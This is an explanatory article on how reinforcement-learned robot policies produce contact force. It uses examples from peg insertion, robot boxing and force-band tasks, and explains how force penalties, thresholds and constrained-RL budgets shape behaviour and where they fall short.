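# Assuring reinforcement-learned robots that must use high force

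## How a learned policy produces force

In reinforcement learning, a computer program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Robot developers use it for tasks whose physics is hard to program by hand. Some of these tasks require strong contact, as when a robot arm presses a connector into its socket until it clicks, or a humanoid pushes itself up off the floor after a fall. Assuring such a robot means showing, with evidence, that it is acceptably safe for a stated use. Evidence about distance and speed can be enough for a robot that only has to keep clear of people and objects, but a robot that has to push also needs evidence about force. The learned program usually works with positions rather than forces.

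### Learning by trial and error

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues, 2024) defines reinforcement learning as a problem in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can over time. In *FORGE*, for example, Noseworthy, Tang and colleagues (2024) trained a robot arm to put a peg 8 mm wide into a socket with half a millimetre to spare. The policy is the learned function, here a neural network, that turns what the robot senses into what it does. Fifteen times a second, it receives an observation made up of the gripper's position and velocity, a rough estimate of the socket's position, an estimate of the contact force and the previous action. It then outputs an action, here a new target position for the gripper and an angle of rotation.

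The reward is a number that the simulator computes at every step. It rises as the peg gets closer to its final position, with one bonus when the peg is centred over the hole and another when it is in the hole. An episode is one attempt and lasts 150 steps, or ten seconds. Over many episodes, the training algorithm adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

At first the actions are close to random, and the algorithm deliberately keeps some randomness in them so that the policy can find better ones. The policy in *Learning Reflexive Behavior for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026), which trains a robot to yield on contact, draws its actions from a bell curve. An arm that jumps between random targets next to a metal socket will hit the socket. The reward can encourage this for a while. A peg jammed against the rim is nearer to its goal than a peg in the air,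 so jamming the peg increases the reward unless the developers subtract some when the contact force passes a threshold.

This kind of exploration can damage the robot, its surroundings or people nearby, as Zhang, Dai and colleagues warn in *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025). Engineers can build hardware that survives it. The robot in *The Open Ant* (2026), for example, has large motors for its size and joint limits that keep its limbs from striking each other. Most developers avoid the problem by training in simulation.

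The other reason is the amount of practice required. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (Bao, Peng and Zhou, 2025) reports that a stable walking gait typically takes tens of millions of interactions. On a physical robot, that would mean months of continuous running, with wear, breakages and a person on hand to set the machine upright. For *Robot Crash Course* (Strauch, Müller and colleagues, 2025), a Disney Research project that taught a two-legged robot to fall softly, the team ran 4,096 simulated robots in parallel on one graphics card for about 48 hours. At 50 decisions a second, that comes to more than four and a half years of robot time. The simulator sometimes produced such large contact forces that the team capped them in training at 10,000 N, about the weight of a tonne, on a 16 kg robot. These extremes are partly due to how the simulator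 calculates contact, but in simulation they don't break any hardware.

Training in simulation is nearly universal for two-legged robots and less common for arms. Almost all the two-legged walking policies that Tang and colleagues reviewed went straight from simulation to the robot, while several assembly policies learned on the real machine, typically with help from human demonstrations. Learning on physical robots goes back to the 1990s, according to *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026). The drawback of simulation is the sim-to-real gap, the difference between how a policy behaves in simulation and on the real robot. No simulator is perfect, as Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues point out in *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025).

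### From an action to a force

The policy in the peg task does not drive the motors. It sets a target 15 times a second, and a conventional controller, running 1,000 times a second, works out how hard to push the gripper towards that target. The rule it follows is impedance control, which makes the robot behave like a spring and damper pulled towards the target position:

F = kp × (target − position) − kd × velocity

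F is the force the controller commands, in newtons. The first term is the spring. Its stiffness, kp, is the controller gain, which is the number of newtons the controller adds for each metre between the gripper and its target. The second term is the damper, which resists motion and keeps the arm from overshooting.

Suppose the gain is 600 N/m and the policy sets a target 2 cm below a hard tabletop. The gripper stops when it reaches the table. Its velocity is then zero, so the damper contributes no force, but the gripper is still 0.02 m above its target. The controller therefore keeps pushing with 600 × 0.02 = 12 N, about the weight of a 1.2 kg object, for as long as the target does not move.

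The same target can produce different forces. Without the table, the gripper would move down another 2 cm, where the force would fall to zero. With a cushion in place of the table that gives by half a centimetre, 1.5 cm of the distance would remain, and the force would be 9 N. The damper also reduces the force while the gripper descends. Noseworthy and colleagues set kd to twice the square root of kp, or about 49 N·s/m for this gain, so a gripper descending at 10 cm/s with 2 cm still to go is pushed with roughly 7 N instead of 12 N.

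The gain and the greatest distance the controller allows between gripper and target together limit how hard the spring can push. In training, Noseworthy and colleagues varied the gain from 400 to 800 N/m and the distance from 1.6 to 2.5 cm, so the strongest push the policy could command ranged from 6.4 to 20 N. The 12 N example uses values near the middle of both ranges.

Other robots use the same rule in other coordinates. *IMPACT* (2026), a system for forceful manipulation, applies it to the hand's orientation as well as its position. The falling robot of Strauch and colleagues receives a target angle for each joint. In *Multi-Resolution Tactile Imitation Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Manipulation* (2026), software converts a target for the hand into joint angles, and a 1,000 Hz controller turns the errors in those angles into motor torques (twisting efforts). The force at the hand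 then also depends on posture. A shoulder torque of 12 N·m produces a force of 24 N when the hand is half a metre from the shoulder, and 48 N when it is a quarter of a metre away.

A policy therefore often sets a force without representing it. *Wrench-ACT* (Hechtl, Blei and colleagues, 2026) calls the contact forces of such policies an "emergent side effect of the controller". A clear example is IndustReal, an earlier assembly method that Noseworthy and colleagues used for comparison. Its policies trained in simulation with gains so low that the arm could push with 3 N at most, then ran on a real arm with gains that allowed 15 N or more.

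Noseworthy and colleagues also measured how the gain affects contact force. They ran policies trained with no penalty for high force on the real robot at two gains, with 45 peg insertions at each. Raising the gain by 50%, from 400 to 600 N/m, raised the mean contact force by 54%, from 6.9 to 10.7 N. On a gear task, the force rose by 45%. The changes in success rate were too small to distinguish from chance. These policies received force readings as part of their observations, but their reward did not depend on force, and the contact force rose almost in proportion to the gain. *Learning Reflexive Behavior*, by contrast, includes force terms in the reward but gives the policy no force readings, so the policy can infer contact only from the last half-second of the robot's own joint data.

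A designer can instead make force part of the policy's action. Hechtl and colleagues set the spring stiffness to zero and trained a policy to output a wrench, the force and torque to apply. The policy learned by imitating human demonstrations, not by reinforcement. It completed 77% of attempts over five tasks when trained on demonstrations in which the operator commanded forces and felt them in return. A policy that learned target positions from the same demonstrations completed 35%, and one trained on ordinary positional demonstrations completed 40%. However, the ordinary positional set-up did better at clipping a fuse onto a rail (96% against 88%). A policy that outputs forces can still command excessive ones.

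### Force, pressure, impulse and energy

Force is the strength of a push or pull at one moment, and holding up a litre of milk takes about 10 N. The effect of a push also depends on pressure, which is force divided by the area it acts on. A thumb can comfortably press a drawing pin with 10 N because the head spreads the force over about a square centimetre. The point applies the same force to an area perhaps a thousand times smaller, so it goes into the wall.

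Impulse is force multiplied by the time it lasts, and it equals the change in an object's momentum. Stopping a hard ball takes the same impulse whether or not the catcher's hands move back with it, but moving them back spreads the impulse over a longer time and so reduces the force. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so a heavy door that swings shut twice as fast delivers four times the energy to fingers caught in its frame.

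These distinctions matter because the spring in the controller accounts for only part of the contact force. If an arm with 3 kg of moving parts hits a hard table at 0.5 m/s, stopping it takes an impulse of 1.5 N·s. If it stops within 0.01 s, the average force is about 150 N, more than ten times the 12 N it exerts at rest. A lower gain reduces the steady force, but the initial impact force depends mainly on speed, mass and the hardness of what the arm hits. Zhang and colleagues accordingly define safe contact as an envelope over time that bounds force, its rate of change and impulse, with energy limits as a complement.

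Even on force alone, the ranking of two policies can depend on whether they are compared by peak force, the highest value during an attempt, or by mean force, the average. In the peg trials of Noseworthy and colleagues, IndustReal had a mean force of 9.5 N and a peak of 21.2 N. A second comparison policy, with neither force readings nor a force penalty, had a mean of 11.8 N and a peak of 17.9 N. IndustReal was gentler on average, but its higher peak matters more if the part is brittle.

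Averages over many attempts can hide rare blows in the same way. Strauch and colleagues simulated falls by a robot with a battery pack on its back, using a policy that gave the pack no special protection. The median force on the pack was 36 N, but in one fall in twenty it exceeded 3,322 N (the 95th percentile).

### When contact is part of the task

A robot that carries boxes across a clear floor should not bump into anything, so its makers can treat contact as a fault and have the robot stop its motors when it detects any. The same safeguard would stop a peg-inserting robot as soon as it began its work. Zhang and colleagues call a task contact-rich when success requires dynamic and sustained contact, with motion and force tightly coupled. Surface grinding and massage are examples. Their definition excludes hitting and catching, where the contact is brief, but contact can't be treated as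 a fault in those tasks either, since a boxing robot is built to land punches.

Raising the alarm's force threshold does not solve this. A snap-fit buckle in the tests by Noseworthy and colleagues needed 15 N to close, so a stop at 10 N would have prevented every insertion, while a stop at 20 N would not protect a part that breaks at 12 N. Too little force can also cause failure. In one task used by Hechtl and colleagues, drawing a line on paper over a cardboard box, pressing the pen too lightly leaves no mark and pressing too hard punctures the cardboard.

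Strong contact alone is therefore not a sign of a fault. Developers have to establish what force is acceptable for a given object at a given moment, how to train a policy to stay within that limit, and how to test that it does before exposing a person or an expensive part to the robot. Someone also has to decide what counts as acceptable, and that may not be the developer.

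## What separates intended force from excessive force

Intended force is the force that the task needs at a given moment on a given object. Excessive force is more than the task needs, or more than the touched object, person or robot can safely bear. "Intended" refers to the task as the developers specified it, not to the robot's own intentions. Force that the developers wanted can still be excessive if it cracks the part.

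Excessive force therefore has two limits, which come from different places. The task sets the need, which is the smallest force that does the job. The things in contact set the tolerance, which is the largest force that all of them can bear. No controller holds a force exactly, so developers also have to allow some margin above the need. The ceiling at any moment is the lower of two values:

ceiling = min(need + margin, tolerance)

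Suppose a robot has to press on a lid with 10 N to close it, and the developers allow a margin of 5 N. If the lid can bear 40 N, the ceiling on the robot's force is 15 N. If it can bear only 12 N, the ceiling is 12 N. If it cracks at 8 N, no acceptable force will close it, so the developers have to change the lid or the way the robot closes it.

A force of 30 N can be excessive even on a lid that can bear 40 N, because the tolerance is often a guess and repeated loading wears parts out. The controller also acts like a spring. At a gain of 600 N/m, a gripper pushing with 30 N has its target 5 cm beyond the surface, and it will lurch towards that target if the lid slips aside. At 10 N, the target is less than 2 cm beyond the surface.

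### Why one number of newtons is not enough

The force needed and the force tolerated both change during a task. A robot closing a snap-fit buckle needs no force while it moves through the air, very little while it feels for the opening, and about 15 N as the buckle closes. Applying 15 N during the search would only grind the buckle against the rim. Zhang and colleagues allow for this by including limits for particular phases and regions in their definition of safe contact. Their two examples are a 5 N limit on a cable and a ban on pressing on a painted surface. A robot wiring a car door might have to follow both rules within the same second.

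Direction also matters. Pushing a peg along the axis of its hole moves it in, while pushing it sideways wedges it against the wall. A sensor that reports only the total force gives the same reading, 13 N, for a push of 12 N along the axis and 5 N sideways as for one of 5 N along the axis and 12 N sideways.

Contacts with the same peak force can also last for very different times. Pressing with 150 N for a minute delivers 6,000 times the impulse of a 150 N blow that lasts a hundredth of a second, and the longer press can squash foam or slowly pull a glued joint apart. Zhang and colleagues count both the brief, high impact at the start of contact and the sustained force afterwards as possible causes of damage.

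Finally, a peg jammed on the rim of a hole and a peg sliding down a tight one can produce the same force reading, but only the sliding peg is making progress. Progress suggests that a force is intended, but developers also have to know what the force is for, because some intended forces produce no progress. Two hands holding a box still in the air, for example, need their full grip the whole time.

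### By-product, means and goal

Contact force can be a by-product of the task. A robot searching for a hole bumps into the surface around the hole, but it needs little or no force to do the task. A light touch can reveal where the rim is. Less force is nearly always better, so a reward that falls as force rises encourages the right behavior.

Force can also be a means of completing a task, as when a robot lifts a box by squeezing it between two hands. Friction holds the box up, and each hand can support a weight equal to the friction coefficient times its pressing force. For a 1 kg box and a coefficient of 0.5, each hand has to press with at least 9.8 N. If the cardboard is dusty and the coefficient drops to 0.25, each hand needs at least 19.6 N. Lifting the box faster also requires more force. The box falls if the hands press less than required, and its sides cave in if they press much harder.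 A reward that simply decreases as force increases would therefore teach the robot to drop the box.

In a punch, force is the goal. Lifting a box takes a minimum force, but a punch has no such physical minimum, so the force needed depends on the rules of the game. Unless those rules say otherwise, a harder punch seems better, and any upper limit has to come from how much force the target can tolerate. Kicks have the same problem, since a force that is right for a ball is excessive if a child is standing in the way.

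Force can play all three roles in one movement. When a humanoid robot punches, its feet push against the floor as a means, its fist strikes as the goal, and its other arm may knock against its own chest as a by-product. A limit on the robot's total contact force would treat these three forces alike.

### Rewarding a punch

Boxing is the hardest case because the robot has to be rewarded for hitting. In *RoboStriker*, Yin, Cao and colleagues (January 2026) trained simulated Unitree G1 humanoids to box against each other. The G1 is a commercial robot, and the version they used has 29 movable joints. Yin, Liu and colleagues published a revised *RoboStriker* in August 2026.

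In the January version, a first policy learned to copy about 14 minutes of motion recorded from professional boxers. A second network compressed those motions into combinations of 32 numbers. At each step, the boxing policy picks one such combination instead of commanding every joint separately, which steers it towards movements like the recorded ones. It practised first against an opponent that stood still and then by self-play, in which both boxers keep learning from fighting each other.

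The obvious way to train a robot to punch is to reward contact with its opponent, but Yin and colleagues write that rewards based on contact alone often produce "body pushing, leaning, or passive collision". Their policy makes 50 decisions a second. If it were rewarded at every step with contact, a robot that leaned on its opponent for one second would collect 50 rewards, while a punch that touched for a twentieth of a second would collect two or three. Yin and colleagues make this claim about contact rewards to explain their design, not to report an experimental result. None of the eight agents in their tournament was trained on contact alone, so it's unclear how strong the effect is.

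Their hit reward combines contact with the motion of the fist. It requires three things at once:

- the contact force on the robot's fist is above a threshold
- the contact force on the opponent's torso is above the same threshold
- the fist is moving towards the opponent's torso faster than a set speed, measured relative to the robot's own torso

The last condition excludes pushing and leaning. If a robot walks into its opponent with its arms still, its fists and torso move at the same speed, so the relative speed is zero and the collision doesn't count, however hard it is. The January paper sets both thresholds at 1.0 without giving units. If they are newtons and metres per second, the force threshold is about the weight of a small apple, and the speed condition excludes most of the contacts that don't count. In the reward, a valid hit has a weight of 50, while the terms for facing, approaching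 and reaching towards the opponent have weights between 0.5 and 1.5.

At least as written, the rule still checks only that something is touching the fist and something is touching the opponent's torso, not that the fist and torso are touching each other. If the robot punched its opponent's raised glove while pressing its shoulder against the opponent's chest, the reward would count a hit.

### What the boxing reward leaves out

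A punch that lands earns a fixed hit reward, no matter how hard it is. In the self-play stage, Yin and colleagues added a term for strength, which subtracts the force on the robot's own torso from the force on the opponent's torso and multiplies the result by 0.3. This term has no upper limit. If the forces are in newtons, 167 N on the opponent adds as much reward as the hit itself, and 1,000 N adds six times as much.

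The strength term doesn't depend on the motion of the fist either. When two robots push chest to chest, the forces on their torsos are equal and cancel out. But a robot that leans on its opponent with a forearm puts force on the opponent's torso and none on its own, so the term rewards leaning. That partly restores the incentive that the hit reward was meant to remove.

The reward has no term for damage to the opponent and doesn't penalize any level of force on the opponent as too high. It also gives little weight to the robot's own safety. Being hit costs 8, so two robots that trade clean, equally strong punches each gain 42 per exchange. The recorded motions may indirectly limit how hard the robot punches, because the policy can't easily depart far from the human boxers' movements, but Yin and colleagues did not convert that limit into newtons.

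In August, Yin and colleagues counted a robot's punch as landed if its contact force was above 10 N. They set no upper limit, so a 12 N tap and a 1,200 N blow counted the same. By this measure, their full method landed 68.5% of its attempts, against 23.1% for a policy trained only against a fixed opponent. The first robot to touch the ground with any part other than its feet loses the bout, so a robot can also win by shoving its opponent over.

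The August version also describes trials on two real G1 robots in a motion-capture room. Cameras tracked markers on each robot's pelvis 100 times a second to give each policy its opponent's position. Yin and colleagues report that the robots carried out stable manoeuvres with contact, and they show pictures, but they give no measured forces, number of hits or record of damage. The trials are evidence that the policies can run on real robots and keep them upright while they exchange blows, but not of how hard the blows are.

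### Damage as a score

A separate boxing environment came out in September. Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Guided Skill Discovery Through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control*, used competitive games to train robots that a person can then steer with a few buttons. One of the games is a 15-second boxing round between two simulated G1 robots, here with 23 movable joints. Each robot starts with 100,000 hit points, and a punch to the torso or head removes some of them:

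damage = 150 × v²

Here v is the speed, in metres per second, at which the glove closes on the surface it strikes. Only motion perpendicular to the surface counts, so a glancing blow removes few points. The formula treats any speed above 12 m/s as 12 m/s, and a hit to the head removes one and a half times as many points as a hit to the body. A punch to the body at 5 m/s removes 3,750 points, and one at 10 m/s removes 15,000. A single punch can remove at most 21,600 points if it hits the body, or 32,400 if it hits the head.

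This score grows with the square of speed, as energy does, rather than with contact force. Leaning earns nothing, since a glove already resting on the opponent has no closing speed and does no damage. Shoving the opponent over doesn't win either, because Rho and colleagues void the round if a robot falls or leaves the arena. They also give damage received the same weight as damage dealt, so trading equal punches gains nothing.

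Unlike *RoboStriker*'s reward, this one includes damage to the opponent, but as something to maximise. A head punch at top speed adds 40.5 to the reward, more than the 30 for winning the round. The cap at 12 m/s removes the incentive to punch faster, but the only penalties for doing so are small, general ones for fast joints and abrupt actions. The only contact force that lowers the reward is between parts of the robot's own body, and it subtracts at most 0.015 per step for each pair of parts, because Rho and colleagues count no more than 50 N. Their hit points are only a game score. The boxing took place entirely in simulation, and nothing links a given number of points to physical damage such as a dented cover or a broken joint.

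Each button triggers one of six learned skills, such as walking, guarding or punching. Rho and colleagues found that some sequences produce movements that neither skill produces alone. For instance, one skill can leave the robot leaning back, and the next then uses the stored momentum to punch much harder than it would from an ordinary stance. Measuring the force of each skill separately would miss this.

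A combat game can reward contact without rewarding strong blows. In another game from the same work, two four-legged robots fence by trying to touch each other's torso with a front foot, and any touch above 1 N wins. The task therefore requires only 1 N, but the reward neither favours nor penalises extra force, so a policy that wins with 200 N does just as well as one that wins with 2 N.

### An acceptable band

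The opposite approach is to set a lower and an upper force limit and count anything outside them as failure. *ForceWAM* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) did this for a real robot arm that had to slide its fingertip along the middle of a force scale while pressing down with 10 N. An attempt succeeded only if the arm completed the whole path, the contact force met a criterion of 5 to 15 N, and there was no safety stop or human intervention.

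The arm learned from recorded data, not by reinforcement. Xu and colleagues collected 200 demonstrations for each type of task and 200 episodes of undirected play in which the arm pressed, slid and let go. The play data showed how force responds to different movements, including some that a successful demonstration would not contain. A success criterion like this applies equally well to a policy trained by reinforcement, since it depends only on what the robot does.

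Xu and colleagues' full system succeeded in 85% of attempts, compared with 40% without the play data and 10 to 20% for the other methods they tested. In the failures they illustrate, two of the other methods lost contact with the scale before the end of the path and a third stalled near the start. A test with only an upper limit on force would not have detected the lost contact, and an arm that pressed with 60 N all the way would have passed a test of whether the fingertip reached the end.

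The band has weaknesses too. Xu and colleagues don't state whether a spike to 16 N lasting a few milliseconds counts as a failure, and many contacts begin with a spike. The limits stay the same along the path, which suits a uniform scale but not a part with a fragile corner. The other conditions they tested, flipping a box with and without an outside push and placing a ring on a pole, had no force band. Xu and colleagues also don't connect the 15 N limit to any harm. Exceeding it indicates poor control of force, but 16 N presumably wouldn't damage a force scale.

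### What excessive force can harm

Developers have to know what could be harmed before they can connect a limit to harm. Zhang and colleagues list workpieces and tools, the robot, its surroundings, and people. Each requires a different measurement.

| What is harmed | Examples of harm | How to measure it without using the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Workpiece or tool | Cracked housing, bent pin, scratched paint | Inspect parts after each attempt; load sample parts until they break |
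| Robot | Stripped gear, overheated motor, cracked cover | Compare joint torques and temperatures with the manufacturer's ratings; inspect the joints |
| Surroundings | Gouged table, displaced fixture | Inspect and measure before and after |
| Person | Pain, bruise, fracture | Measure force and pressure on an instrumented dummy and compare them with published limits |

Both sides of a contact experience the same force but rarely tolerate the same amount, so the weakest thing in contact sets the limit. If a robot's finger presses against a steel fixture with 100 N, the fixture presses back with 100 N, and the finger is likely to fail first. The weakest thing may be something the developers weren't thinking about, as when a robot gripping a tool injures the hand of the person holding the other end.

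For people, Zhang and colleagues consider comfort, trust and whether the person can predict what the robot will do, as well as physical injury. A light but unexpected tap on the back of the neck might leave no mark and still be unacceptable. They separate the choice of a sensible plan from the safety of the contact itself, because a robot can choose the right action and carry it out with too much force. For example, a robot with a harmless plan to hand someone a cup could still do harm by pushing it into their chest with 80 N.

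A punch, which the survey leaves out, can cause the same harms. It can damage the opponent, the robot's own hand and, if the robot misses or falls, whatever is next to the ring.

### Whether "excessive" only means "penalised"

A sceptic could argue that "excessive" force is just whatever force the designer chose to penalise. This is true during training, because the policy learns from the reward and has no other information about which forces are acceptable. Under the *RoboStriker* reward, for example, no force on the opponent is excessive. If a designer raises a penalty threshold from 10 to 20 N, the policy is no longer penalised for a 15 N push, although the part is as fragile as before. The boxing and sliding papers also support the sceptic's view, since none of them derives its thresholds, speed cap or band from a measurement of damage.

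Damage and injury can be measured independently of the reward. Suppose one policy is trained with a force threshold of 10 N and another with 20 N, and each inserts 100 connectors. An inspector who knows nothing about the rewards can count the cracked ones. If the 10 N policy cracks none and the 20 N policy cracks nine, the higher threshold was too high for these connectors, whatever its designer believed. Force can also be measured when it isn't part of the reward. Noseworthy and colleagues measured contact forces on a real arm running policies that had no force penalty.

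Developers can often measure the force a task needs, too, by lowering the force until the buckle no longer closes or the box begins to slip. When force is a by-product or a means, both parts of the definition therefore depend on facts about the object and the task, and a designer can get those facts wrong.

The measurement has to be independent of the reward. If the same wrist sensor supplies both the penalty in training and the evidence afterwards, the policy can score well on both while the robot's elbow dents a cabinet. The sensor doesn't register contact at the elbow, but inspecting the cabinet would reveal the dent.

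This reply only partly answers the sceptic's objection. A measurement can show how many connectors crack, but someone still has to decide whether one in a thousand is acceptable, given what a connector costs and who bears the loss. The objection is strongest for boxing, because the rules determine how much force is needed. If a touch of 1 N scores a point, a blow far above 1 N is excessive, but the same blow may be exactly what a game of hit points requires. The opponent's tolerance, however, is a physical fact that a developer could measure by striking a spare robot at increasing speeds until a cover, joint or sensor fails. The developer could then set the ceiling below that point. Neither boxing project reports such a test.

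## Penalties and constraints inside the training objective

Once developers have set a ceiling for contact force, they have to build it into training, because a policy learns only from its reward. The simplest way is to lower the reward whenever the force exceeds a threshold. Noseworthy and colleagues did this in *FORGE*, published as a preprint in 2024 and in *IEEE Robotics and Automation Letters* in 2025.

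### The excess-force penalty

At every step of training, they add this term to the reward:

R = −β × max(0, ‖F‖ − F_th)

Here ‖F‖ is the size of the contact force in newtons, F_th is the force threshold, and β is the reward lost for each newton above the threshold. For the peg task, β is 0.2. If the threshold is 7.5 N, a contact force of 12.5 N exceeds it by 5 N and lowers the reward for that step by 1. A force of 7 N brings no penalty, so the policy can still touch the socket to search for the hole. The penalty does not depend on the force's direction, so a push into the hole lowers the reward as much as an equal push against the wall.

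Some earlier projects also used a force threshold, but kept it fixed throughout training, often at a high value such as 40 N, mainly to prevent damage. Small parts can slip in the gripper at much lower forces. Noseworthy and colleagues varied the threshold between 5 and 10 N during training and gave it to the policy as an input. One network therefore learned to work under a range of thresholds, and a user can set the threshold at deployment without retraining. For a connector, the threshold has to be above the insertion force, which the data sheet often gives.

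The penalty is no longer computed when the policy runs on the real robot. The threshold is only one of the policy's inputs, and whether the arm stays below it depends on what the network learned in simulation.

### What the penalty changed on a real arm

Noseworthy and colleagues ran 855 trials on a real arm, covering 19 combinations of method and task with 45 trials each. The 45 trials were spread over five positions of the fixed part and three levels of error in the robot's estimate of that position, up to 5 mm. For each method, they averaged over three policies trained from different random starting points. These are the results for the 8 mm peg:

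| Policy | Success | Mean force | Average peak force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 84% | 5.51 N | 12.84 N |
| No penalty, gain 600 N/m | 71% | 10.66 N | 16.58 N |
| No penalty, gain 400 N/m | 64% | 6.94 N | 11.94 N |
| Baseline | 64% | 11.81 N | 17.93 N |

The full method did better than the baseline on all three measures, but the improvement can't be credited to the penalty alone, because the baseline also lacked force readings and dynamics randomisation (varying friction, gains and other physical properties in simulation). The penalty's effect is clearer in a comparison with the policy that lacked only the penalty and ran at 600 N/m, since the full method also ran at a gain in the middle of the training range. Adding the penalty roughly halved the mean force and cut the average peak force by 23%. The success rate rose by 13 percentage points, but with 45 trials per policy, that could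 be due to chance.

With a lower gain of 400 N/m and no penalty, the arm had a slightly lower average peak force on the peg task than the full method, but a higher mean force. On the gear task, both were lower, with a mean of 6.52 N against 7.95 N and a peak of 10.97 N against 15.10 N. However, the arm succeeded less often, at 64% against 84% on the peg and 82% against 98% on the gear. The lower gain limits every push, including the ones the task needs. On a third task, threading a nut onto a bolt, the policies without the penalty always let the nut slip out of the gripper, so there are no figures for them.

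The paper doesn't state which threshold applied in these trials. A separate test of different gains used 7.5 N, and thresholds in training went up to 10 N. The average peak force was 12.84 N, so if the threshold was within the training range, a typical attempt exceeded it at least briefly.

The mean force can be low even with such peaks. A successful peg insertion took 2.8 seconds on average, or about 42 decisions. If the force were 5.1 N at 40 of them and 12.8 N at the other two, the mean would be 5.5 N. With a threshold of 7.5 N, only the two peaks would reduce the policy's reward, by about 2.1 in total.

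In 180 peg trials at five gains, policies that received force readings kept the force consistently low, while policies without them often went above 7.5 N at the higher gains. Noseworthy and colleagues conclude that the policy stays within the threshold across gains, but here too they plot each trial's mean force, not its peak.

### Finding the threshold by trial

Sometimes the user doesn't know how much force a part needs. The policies in *FORGE* also learn to predict whether an attempt has succeeded, and Noseworthy and colleagues used this prediction to tune the force threshold automatically. The robot starts with a threshold of 7.5 N. If time runs out before it predicts success, it raises the threshold by 5 N and tries again.

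They tested the procedure ten times on the snap-fit buckle, which needs 15 N to close. The thresholds were therefore 7.5, 12.5 and 17.5 N, and a policy that stayed within them would close the buckle only on the third execution. This happened in nine of the ten trials. In the other, the buckle closed on the second execution, so the arm must have exceeded its 12.5 N threshold by at least 2.5 N. In two of the ten trials, the policy failed to detect that the buckle had closed.

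In these trials the robot always started from the same position, with no added error. When Noseworthy and colleagues varied the starting position and set a high enough threshold from the outset, only six of ten attempts succeeded. They blame the failures on an unstable grasp that let the part slip during contact, and conclude that one threshold can't suit every phase of such a task.

The tuning procedure finds only the force that the task needs, so its user needs a separate upper limit based on what the buckle tolerates. If a buckle fails to close because it is crooked or there is dirt in the socket, raising the threshold would make the robot press harder without fixing the problem.

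### When exceeding the threshold raises the reward

A policy trained to maximise reward will exceed the force threshold if doing so gains more reward than the penalty removes. Suppose success earns a reward of 20, β is 0.2 and the threshold is 7.5 N. A gentle search never exceeds the threshold and succeeds in 70% of attempts, for an average reward of 14. A rougher strategy forces the peg past the rim by pushing with 17.5 N for two steps and succeeds in 95% of attempts. The penalty is 2 × 0.2 × 10 = 4 per attempt, so the average reward is 19 − 4 = 15, and training will favour the rougher strategy.

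Raising β to 0.3 reverses the result, because the rougher strategy now earns 19 − 6 = 13 and the gentle one still earns 14. If a developer later raises the success bonus to 30 to speed up learning, the gentle strategy earns 21 and the rougher one 22.5, so training favors the rougher strategy again even though the force penalty hasn't changed. If β is very large, the policy can earn more early in training, when most contacts are clumsy, by staying away from the socket than by learning to use it.

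Under a linear penalty, exceeding the force threshold by 20 N for one step adds the same penalty as exceeding it by 1 N for 20 steps, even though the 20 N excess is far more likely to crack something. Squaring the excess makes the penalty for the single large one 20 times the total for the 20 small ones. *Constraint-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Variable Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Robotic Insertion* (He and Deng, 2026) uses a squared penalty that starts at 90% of the limit, which gives the policy an incentive to reduce force before it reaches the limit.

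This work builds on *FORGE* and takes place entirely in simulation, where an arm pushes a peg into a hole tilted by about 17 degrees. Its test is stricter than one based on mean force, because an attempt counts as compliant only if the peg goes in and the force along the hole stays within the limit at every simulation step, 120 times a second. Sideways forces don't count. With limits between 6.5 and 9 N, the policy inserted the peg in 96.5% of attempts, but only 85.8% of attempts were compliant, so in roughly one attempt in nine the peg went in but the force exceeded the limit.

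He and Deng also tested whether it helps to give the policy the limit as an input, by training a second policy with the same reward but without that input. Averaged over all conditions, the two policies' results were too close to tell apart. At 6.5 N, the tightest limit used in training, the policy that received the limit complied in 36.9% of attempts and the other in 3.1%. The difference is hard to see under a loose limit because a policy that doesn't receive the limit will often comply with it anyway.

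When He and Deng lowered the limit further, to 5.5 N, no attempt was compliant, yet most of the pegs still went in. The policy pushed more gently than before but kept trying to insert the peg, and it had not been trained to stop and report that the limit was too low. Compliance also fell under conditions outside its training, to 14.9% with higher friction, 32.5% with a stiffer contact, and zero when they combined all their changes. They say that they validated compliance with the force limit by experiment and cannot guarantee it.

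### A budget instead of a price

Choosing β means deciding how much reward a newton is worth, which is hard to justify to anyone outside the project. Constrained reinforcement learning lets developers state a limit instead. It keeps the force out of the reward, counts it as a separate cost and sets a budget for that cost:

maximise E[Σ γᵗ r_t] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c_t] ≤ d

E is the average over many attempts, and Σ adds up the steps of each attempt. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so later steps count a little less. The reward at step t is r_t, the cost c_t might be the number of newtons above the threshold, and d is the budget. A policy that inserts every peg but exceeds the budget doesn't count as a solution.

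Most training algorithms can't handle such a condition directly, so a common approach is to turn it back into a price that adjusts itself. The algorithm maximises

average reward − λ × (average cost − d)

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, plays the same role as β. After each round of training, the algorithm updates it:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (average cost − d))

The step size η determines how fast λ changes. Suppose the budget is 2, the step size is 0.1 and λ is currently 0.5. If the average cost in the latest round is 5, λ rises by 0.3 to 0.8, and the training objective penalizes force more heavily. If the cost then falls to 1, λ drops to 0.7. When training settles, λ stops changing at a value that keeps the cost at the budget, or falls to zero if the policy would stay within the budget without a penalty.

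In the earlier example with a bonus of 20, an automatic multiplier would have risen until it ruled out the rougher strategy, and it would have risen again when the developer increased the bonus. This is an advantage over a fixed β. The policy can still exceed its budget during training, while λ is rising. Some implementations also cap the multiplier. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (Zeng and Dixit, 2025) does this for a walking robot. Once λ reaches its cap, a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty.

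### What an average lets through

The budget applies to an average, and an average can hide a dangerous attempt. Suppose the cost is the peak force in each attempt and the budget is 10 N. A policy that peaks at 5 N in 99 attempts and at 500 N in one has an average of

(99 × 5 + 1 × 500) / 100 = 9.95 N

The policy satisfies the budget, although the 500 N blow might break a wrist as well as a connector. Training gives the policy no reason to eliminate this blow if the other attempts are gentle enough to offset it.

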